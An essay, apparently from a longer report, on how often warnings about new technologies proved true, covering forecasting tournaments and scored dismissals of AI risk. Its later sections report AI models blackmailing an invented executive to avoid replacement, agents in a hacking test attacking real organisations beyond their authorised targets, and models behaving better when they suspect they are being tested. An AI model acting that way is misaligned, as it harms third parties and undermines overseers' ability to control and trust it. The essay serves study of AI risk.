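The burden of proof explains much of the rest of the difference. Mazur judged each warning true or false, whereas Hansen's group left 32 cases open. If all 32 turned out to be harmless, the false positives would rise to 36 out of 88, or 41 per cent. This is close to Mazur's figure only by coincidence, but it shows how much the result depends on the open cases. The group classed another 32 cases as either real risks or false positives, and 12.5 per cent of those were false positives.

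The two standards lead to different verdicts on cyclamate. Mazur and Jacobson cleared it of the dangers that had led to the ban. Hansen and Tickner put it under "the jury is still out", presumably because of the newer suspicions. But their own definition concerns the risk originally suspected, so the newer suspicions shouldn't matter much, and cyclamate could reasonably be counted as the fifth false positive.

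### Disputed verdicts

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but thought loose criteria had produced its result. He objected that Hansen's group had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm. He wrote that they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and had counted the assumption that children eat contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks from dioxin were real. Such criteria could hide false positives even if there were many.

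Some entries in the list support his point. It counts MSG as a real risk, for example, though the FDA classes it as generally safe. But the "real risk" category also includes lung cancer from second-hand smoke, damage to the ozone layer and global warming, and no reasonable change of criteria would turn those into false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner conceded that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, but were confident that genuine false positives were few. Some of their "jury is still out" verdicts now look weaker. They used more than a page to explain why mobile phones belonged in that category, but in 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

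The two projects probably disagree about particular hazards as well as about method. Hansen and Tickner name Mazur as a source for seven of the 88 alleged false positives, and confirmed none of those seven as false. They judged two, MSG and mercury in fish, to be real risks. They left a third, the cranberry scare, undecided, while Resources calls it a false alarm.

### Lists with a slant

Neither list is a random sample. Mazur's cases had all made the news. A review in the journal Choice, quoted by Mazur's publisher, pointed out that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that drew no attention and later proved true. Even if the 31 cases had been a random sample, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of true warnings would be roughly 39 to 75 per cent.

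Hansen's list has a more obvious slant, because critics of regulation wrote most of it. Almost a third of the entries cite a 1998 booklet from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group that has taken money from food and chemical companies. The group's collection of "unfounded" scares had grown from 20 to 28 by 2004. If writers with a motive to find false alarms produced a list in which so few entries really were false alarms, that weakens their case. But the list can't show how common needless regulation is, because it leaves out the justified rules that no critic attacked.

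The comparison with ignored warnings has the same weakness. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, meaning real dangers on which governments failed to act. Their false negatives came largely from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor, whose editors had deliberately chosen such cases. For the first volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution and received none that they considered suitable. That counts slightly against the critics, but it doesn't show how many warnings were false.

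### From food additives to killer drones

Nearly all of these warnings were about products that people already used. When Verrett went on television, cyclamate was in shops across the country, so it was clearly possible to make it, produce it cheaply and get hold of it. The only open question was whether it was hurting people, which scientists could test by feeding it to rats. A warning about swarms of assassin drones or a hostile gene drive would come true only if several more things went wrong first. Fewer such warnings probably come true, but neither study shows how many fewer.

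The counts also reflect little about the scale of harm. Acid rain counts as a "real risk" because it damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although most American forests showed no known harm. A count that classifies this damage the same way as forests dying across a continent can't show how often the frightening version of a warning comes true.

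Mazur and Hansen's group did not set out to score the experts who dismissed the warnings, and the share of warnings that proved true does not show how often those experts were wrong. Mazur's result, 18 true warnings and 13 false alarms, is consistent with different error rates. If experts had dismissed 10 of the false alarms and 3 of the true warnings, 3 of their 13 dismissals, or 23 per cent, would have been wrong. If they had dismissed all 31 warnings, 58 per cent of their dismissals would have been wrong.

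The evidence needed for such a score exists. On the day of Verrett's interview, the head of the FDA, Herbert Ley, declared cyclamate safe "within the present state of knowledge". His department banned it less than three weeks later, but his statement has held up on cancer and birth defects.

Each of Hansen's 88 entries began with somebody saying that a danger was imaginary or exaggerated, so the entries can also be read as dismissals. Of these, 28 were wrong, 4 were clearly right, and most of the others are unresolved or irrelevant. That is a poor record, but most of the dismissals came from think tanks and polemical writers, many of whom were complaining about rules already in force. The record is not a fair basis for judging specialists who reply to a new warning in their own field.

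### The missing dataset

People who warn about AI often hear that every generation panics about new technology and is always wrong. Some have responded by proposing a public dataset of past claims that a technology would bring catastrophe. It would record whether the people building the technology shared the fear and whether the claim could have withstood scrutiny at the time. The proposal estimated that the work was worth up to $20,000.

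As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dataset of past warnings that shows how many were true. Existing collections mostly gather false alarms. In *Health Scares*, MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues (2023) defined a health scare as a threat "later shown to be unfounded", so every case in their review is false by definition. The Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings about the dangers of bicycles, novels and the telephone, also focuses on false alarms.

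A better dataset would start the way Lawless's team did, with everything that alarmed the public in a given period, and then keep all 200 episodes or a random sample of them. Its compilers would have to record who dismissed each warning, and on what grounds, before looking up how it ended. Even this dataset could never include a warning of human extinction that came true.

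## Numerical forecasts by experts, scored against events

Researchers can avoid most of the arguments over old warnings by asking experts for numerical forecasts before the event. When Fermi said "remote" he meant 10 per cent, which Rabi learned only by asking. An expert who writes "10 per cent by the end of 2027" gives both the probability and the date when anyone can check the outcome. Researchers can also average numbers over dozens of questions, which they can't do with words like "hype" or "science fiction".

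### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. If it rains on 30 per cent of days in some town, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which days are more likely to be wet.

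The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards people for telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

B = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect an average score of

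q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second term comes from chance, and skill cannot remove it.

Even very good forecasters are far from perfect. Superforecasters, people who finished near the top of earlier forecasting tournaments, typically score 68.9 on ForecastBench's index, where 50 is guessing and 100 is omniscience. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that somebody could get the same score by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to everything that didn't. That equals a Brier score of about 0.10. Ordinary people average 62.8, or about 0.14.

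### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock began collecting political and economic predictions in the 1980s, eventually from 284 experts, and published the results in 2005. Harford described the experts as "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". According to Nate Silver in *The Signal and the Noise*, about 15 per cent of the events that the experts said had no chance of happening did happen, and about 25 per cent of those they called certain did not.

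A flat "no" from one of these experts was therefore wrong about one time in seven. Famous anecdotes can't provide a failure rate like this. But the questions were about governments and economies, and a physicist who says a machine can't work may be more reliable than a political scientist who says a government can't fall.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, biology, nuclear war or climate. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about human extinction could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

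*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the forecasting tournament's stages. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed groups, revising their forecasts each time. In a fourth stage, they saw another group's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Months of debate did little to bring the two sides together. In the final forecasts, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

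By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with those answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved and the resulting Brier score.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
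|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

Somebody who knew nothing and said 50 per cent each time would have scored 0.25 on all four.

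### What one gold medal proves

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. The median superforecaster had expected this to happen in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

A single Brier score of 0.95 is weak evidence of bad judgment, even though the score is very poor. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 40 unrelated events a 2.3 per cent chance, there is still a 61 per cent chance that at least one will happen, and critics will quote the forecast for that event.

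A surprising result is more useful than an expected one for comparing two forecasters. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 8 per cent, while Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Christiano wrote that if AI won gold, somebody who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight (16 ÷ 8). If it did not, Christiano should get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight (92 ÷ 84). He added that neither had thought very carefully about the question, so it would also be reasonable not to change the weights much. By the same method, the gold medal favours the tournament's experts over its superforecasters by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one.

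The superforecasters have less excuse for all four surprises together, because bad luck is a poor explanation. Their forecasts put the chance of all four happening at no more than 2.3 per cent, the probability they gave the least likely one. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance would have been about 3 in 100,000, but they were linked, because anybody who underestimated language models would get all four wrong.

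Bad timing is a better explanation, because the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the summer of 2025, the IMO medal surprised specialists much less. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* pointed out that models already on sale could solve one of that year's medium-difficulty problems and come close on others.

Tournament participants did have one warning that forecasts of AI progress could be too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted a score of about 13 per cent on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022. The actual score was 50 per cent, and Steinhardt published it while the tournament was still running. In his next contest the forecasters were too low again, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more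 than the forecasters did. In the tournament, however, experts did better than superforecasters on AI, so neither group is reliably more accurate.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individuals in either group did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change formula did well partly because many questions were about rare disasters, which did not happen. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

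### Virologists and the troubleshooting test

A shorter forecast went wrong even faster. Around the start of 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The figure rose to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

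Most of the forecasters did not expect AI to match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model appears to have done so in April 2025. The test, from the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures the ability to identify what has gone wrong in a difficult virology experiment. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The model scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the virologists when both answered the same questions.

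The forecasters thus put an event at least five years away when it was a few months away. SecureBio published the test only that April, so the forecasters probably had no series of earlier scores to extrapolate from, and trend lines beat individual judgment in the tournament. By the forecasters' own estimates, the news should have made them considerably more worried about epidemics.

### The expert panel since 2025

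*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an ongoing version of these surveys. Every month the institute questions 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the questions concern 2030 or later, but events have already outpaced several of the forecasts.

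The forecasts in the table come from Murphy and colleagues and from three of the institute's reports, *Wave 2* (2025), *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The outcomes for mathematics come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

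| Question | Median expert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of research-style problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the hours a human expert needs | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
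| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% chance by 2027 | OpenAI published a solution found by AI in September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a prize of a million dollars. OpenAI's solution is to the one about the equations of fluid flow, and the rules require at least two years between publication and any prize. If the institute counts the solution, a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.81. The panel was badly divided, and a quarter of its experts gave at least even odds of a solution by 2030. Other specialists' forecasts were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind around 2054.

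The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's report noted that the test then had only 15 hard problems, so 33 per cent meant solving five. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

Numerical answers can mislead too. The institute first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance. It corrected this in *Introducing LEAP* after a critic pointed out that the question was about how panel members would judge progress in 2030, not how likely rapid progress was.

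People who expect fast progress have done better, at least on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 volunteers, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. They underestimated the results on a test of computer use (60 per cent forecast, 72.6 actual) and a cybersecurity test (62 per cent forecast, 82 actual). Volunteers who expected human-level machines only after 2030 did as well as the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, made new forecasts for 2026 that January. Within weeks she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), because her forecasts for software already looked much too low.

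### Forecasts of things that came late or not at all

The tournament participants who underestimated AI were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts' forecast was 60 times the actual amount, a much larger error than any they made on an AI test.

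Long-range forecasts by enthusiasts have done worse. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the world of 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later split the description into 105 claims and had 34 volunteers judge them. More than half of the verdicts were plainly "false", and Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had done much better. Some of what he described arrived a few years late. For example, he wrote that people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, and Murphy and colleagues report that 6 per cent of American adults now turn to AI for companionship or emotional support every day.

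Kurzweil also expected automated driving on nearly all roads by 2019, and car industry executives were hardly more cautious. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. A month later Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened. The median expert on the panel now expects driverless cars to provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, nine years after Zimmer's deadline for a majority. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster gives lower numbers because he thinks AI's abilities grow faster than companies can put them to use, since a company has to deal with the rules of one city after another.

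Zimmer and Musk were selling something, and neither gave probabilities. A date given without a probability counts as a 100 per cent forecast, which gets the worst score, 1, if it fails, so comparing them with people who hedged is slightly unfair. AI company leaders have been more accurate lately. Todd thinks that what they promised within six months has tended to arrive in six to eighteen months. He also cites an estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that was widely thought extreme. Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has some interest in this conclusion, but he also publishes his own failed forecasts.

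Reviews of older forecasts show no general bias toward optimism or pessimism. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called "very likely" to appear by the end of the century, including home computers, programmed dreams and personal flying platforms. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged fewer than half to have arrived on time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were good, a far better rate than in any other field. A list like this mostly reveals excessive optimism, since it can't include inventions that nobody thought of.

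Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, checked a wider collection of forecasts in 2013. Forecasts that used quantitative methods were more accurate than those that relied on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The forecast dates were too early about as often as they were too late. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, however, concluded in 2019 that nobody could learn much from such studies about how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead, because most old forecasts were too vague to score and hardly any came with probabilities.

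The direction of recent misses seems to depend on what had to change. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on tests that a company can run on its own computers, and overestimated it on things that need factories, roads or permits. Revenue is an exception, because forecasters underestimated it too. Epoch AI's volunteers expected three leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

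### From capability to harm

People who underestimated AI's abilities may still have overestimated its dangers, as forecasters did in the best test so far. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to do three tasks needed to rebuild a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had the AI models of mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 superforecasters and specialists had predicted.

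The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the novices with AI to complete all three tasks. Only 5.2 per cent (four people) did, against 6.6 per cent (five people) of those without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but a 27 per cent success rate would have meant about 20 people. Superforecasters were closest, at 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest away, at 40 per cent, perhaps because they forget how hard it was to learn to handle cells. The groups of forecasters were too small for the ranking to be certain.

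In 2025, forecasters expected AI to do well on a written virology test several years later than it did, and their forecasts of how much it would help beginners in the laboratory were about five times too high. In the terms used for the case histories, they underestimated a capability and overestimated access. Of the 65 who answered again after hearing the laboratory result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate changed little, from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

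A different measure from the same year suggests the reverse. Epoch AI's volunteers gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks from "medium" to "high", and it did. But Active Site's trial is better evidence about novices in 2025, because it observed people attempting the tasks, while OpenAI's rating is a judgment about what might go wrong. The trial can't show what newer models could do, or what trained biologists could do with them.

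The tournament was meant to settle whom to trust about catastrophe, but it hasn't done so. The 38 resolved questions covered subjects such as mathematics tests and hydrogen prices. The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk.

Waiting for events will not resolve the largest disagreements quickly either. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a terrible epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent. A year without one favours the first expert by 0.997 to 0.985, a ratio of 1.012. It would take 57 such years to double the credibility of the first expert's estimate relative to the second's, but a single epidemic would favour the second by five to one. A decade without a rare disaster is therefore very weak evidence that a sceptic's estimate was right.

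Forecasts of smaller harms can be scored sooner. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute reports that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The survey also asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds. Two days after it closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This was much of what the question was about, but it did not count because the models had already been released. The mismatch fits the complaint in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) that tidy tournament questions don't resemble the messy situations people face.

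The panel's cybercrime forecast should be among the first of its harm forecasts to be scored, because the FBI normally publishes each year's total the following spring. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cybercrime in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's total covers every kind of online crime, although its report on 2025 also gave a separate count of complaints and losses involving AI.

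## Dismissals of warnings about advanced AI

Before experts gave numerical forecasts in tournaments, they mostly gave their views on AI in articles and interviews. Many were replying to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that people might build a machine much cleverer than themselves, give it goals that don't match their own, and lose control of it for good. He did not predict when this would happen. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates soon expressed similar fears, and journalists asked AI researchers whether they agreed.

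Bostrom's scenario replaces one of the usual links, access, with misbehaviour. No terrorist or government has to obtain the AI system, because the system does the harm itself, but it has to act against the wishes of the people who run it.

### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, answered Bostrom in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes his evidence. That March, the American Association for AI had asked 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf. The question was when people would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never.

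Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he could count 92.5 per cent of the fellows as agreeing with him. But the answer "more than 25 years" covers very different forecasts. One fellow, quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, expected superintelligence to take centuries. Someone who expected it in 2042 would have chosen the same answer, and so might someone who saw a 40 per cent chance of it by 2041, because a single date can't express odds.

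Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had never asked the fellows about a threat to humanity. Russell had taken the survey himself, and he was worried even though he had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. Only 29 of the 100 replied, so this isn't strong evidence either. Dafoe and Russell also cited Rutherford's "moonshine" remark as a reason not to bet against human ingenuity.

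On 2 November Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his data and wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements. Little has been settled so far. All 80 fellows rejected the idea that superintelligence would arrive within ten years, and they were right, since in March 2026 no machine met Bostrom's definition, which includes social skills and general wisdom. Etzioni's own 25-year forecast runs until 2041.

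Etzioni also made an argument that doesn't depend on dates. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". He was right that an intelligent machine need not act on its own. But customers want machines that do, and the leading companies now sell AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

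In 2020 Oren Etzioni named the events that would make him worry about advanced AI, which sceptics rarely do. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect gas, and they included self-driving cars and AI doctors. He expected ample time between the first of these events and human-level AI. A commenter in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum discussion, pointed out that if the gap is short, people should start worrying much sooner. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, though Etzioni may have meant cars that can drive anywhere.

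### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted dismissal. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* has the original interview, from late February 2015. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

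For years, Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, though the danger he named varied. In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, it is "evil superintelligence", while Stanford GSB (2017) quotes a version about "evil AI killer robots". Russell later compared AI research instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

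Ng made at least three claims in the 2015 interview, and they have aged differently. He said he saw no path from the software of the day to software that turns evil, and that such software might be hundreds or thousands of years off, but "evil" is too vague a term for either claim to be judged. He also said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His example was machine translation, where systems had trained on more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Researchers found a better design, the transformer, in 2017. But today's models still train on vastly more text than any person reads, so he may have been right about how differently people learn and wrong about how much that difference would matter.

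Ng's claim that the work wasn't productive has aged worst. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, published a method for training AI systems from people's judgments about which of two behaviours is better. They were studying how to make a machine do what people want, the problem Ng thought it was too early to work on. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

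### Machines without a survival instinct

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun (2019), in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published on 26 September, attacked the misbehaviour link directly. Yann LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. The argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to pursue goals and doesn't supply the goals.
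2. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection favoured those drives.
3. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they will have whatever goals people give them.

Zador and LeCun pointed to female Asian elephants as evidence that intelligence and dominance don't always go together. The elephants are very clever and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The two thought people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that it might put many people out of work. But they wrote in Scientific American that even in the worst case, "the robots will remain under our command".

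Russell usually replies that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, so a survival drive can appear without evolution. When he and LeCun argued about this online that autumn, LeCun answered that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

The third step also has a gap, because language models learn by imitating text that people wrote, and people did go through natural selection. In June 2025 Anthropic described tests in which models from several companies received information that an invented firm was about to replace them. Many of the models blackmailed an invented executive. The researchers had built the situation to leave few other options, so the tests show only that models can behave this way.

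### An attack during a test

The clearest evidence on misbehaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking test under deliberately permissive conditions, in which AI agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, counts 19 instances of such action between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The attack failed and did no known harm.

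One explanation is that the model thought everything was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in versions where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent results.

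Zador and LeCun could fairly answer that none of this resembles a bid for power, because Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task. But they had assured readers that intelligence would serve the goals people set, and here a model pursued the goal while ignoring the limits that came with it. Bostrom's scenario requires that behavior and does not require a desire to dominate.

It is harder to establish how common such behaviour is outside hacking tests. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. It searched its records, examining 9.2 million transcripts more closely, and found no other case as severe. Models may also be improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol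 did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models also attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

### How long FrontierMath would last

The sceptics' record on capability is much worse. In *FrontierMath*, the announcement of 8 November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) quote the mathematician Terence Tao as calling FrontierMath's problems "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, basically the only way to solve them without a real expert was to have a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, work on them, perhaps with the help of AI and algebra software. People often quote him instead as saying that the problems would resist AI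 for several years. At the time of the announcement, the best models solved less than 2 per cent of them.

Tao wasn't answering a warning, so his remark isn't strictly a dismissal, but it is a judgment about AI capability made on a known date by one of the world's best mathematicians. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, though the benchmark includes easier problems than the ones Tao had seen. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, added a fourth and harder tier in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, published by the Chinese technology news site 量子位, reported on 12 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in that tier and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

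OpenAI's models may have benefited from familiarity with the original FrontierMath questions, because OpenAI had paid for and owned 300 of them. That concern doesn't apply to open problems, because nobody had the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists several that were resolved in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The fluid-flow solution followed in September.

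Tao has complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics and keep quiet about its failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure it. They chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that mathematicians had not solved, picked for interest and difficulty, and gave five AI models $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent, and the other models solved none.

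Tao had also told Epoch AI, in an interview around the time of the FrontierMath launch, that he didn't see AI doing mathematical research unassisted within three to four years. Richard Borcherds, another leading mathematician, guessed that AI would take about ten years to overtake humans. Both were discussing the automation of most research, and people still choose most of the problems, so a model that solves a problem someone gives it doesn't quite contradict them.

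### Simulated company networks

AISI's testers, whose job is to measure AI's hacking skills, were also surprised. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two models had compromised the hardest one in every completed run, without human help or a route planted by the designers. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, notes that AISI had expected this test to hold "for a lot longer".

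The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. In 2002 Green quoted officials who thought a serious cyberattack on the United States would take terrorists $200 million and five years. One simulated company is a far smaller target than a country, but the comparison gives some idea of how quickly expertise is getting cheaper. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network either, so the test measured capability but not whether a real company's security staff would have caught the intruder.

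### Verdicts on the dismissals

| Expert | The denial | Link | Events to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence lies more than 25 years off | Capability | None yet; the period ends in 2041 | Unresolved |
| Ng, 2015 | AI that turns evil may be hundreds of years away | Misbehaviour | Models have attacked real targets in tests; "evil" is undefined | Unresolved |
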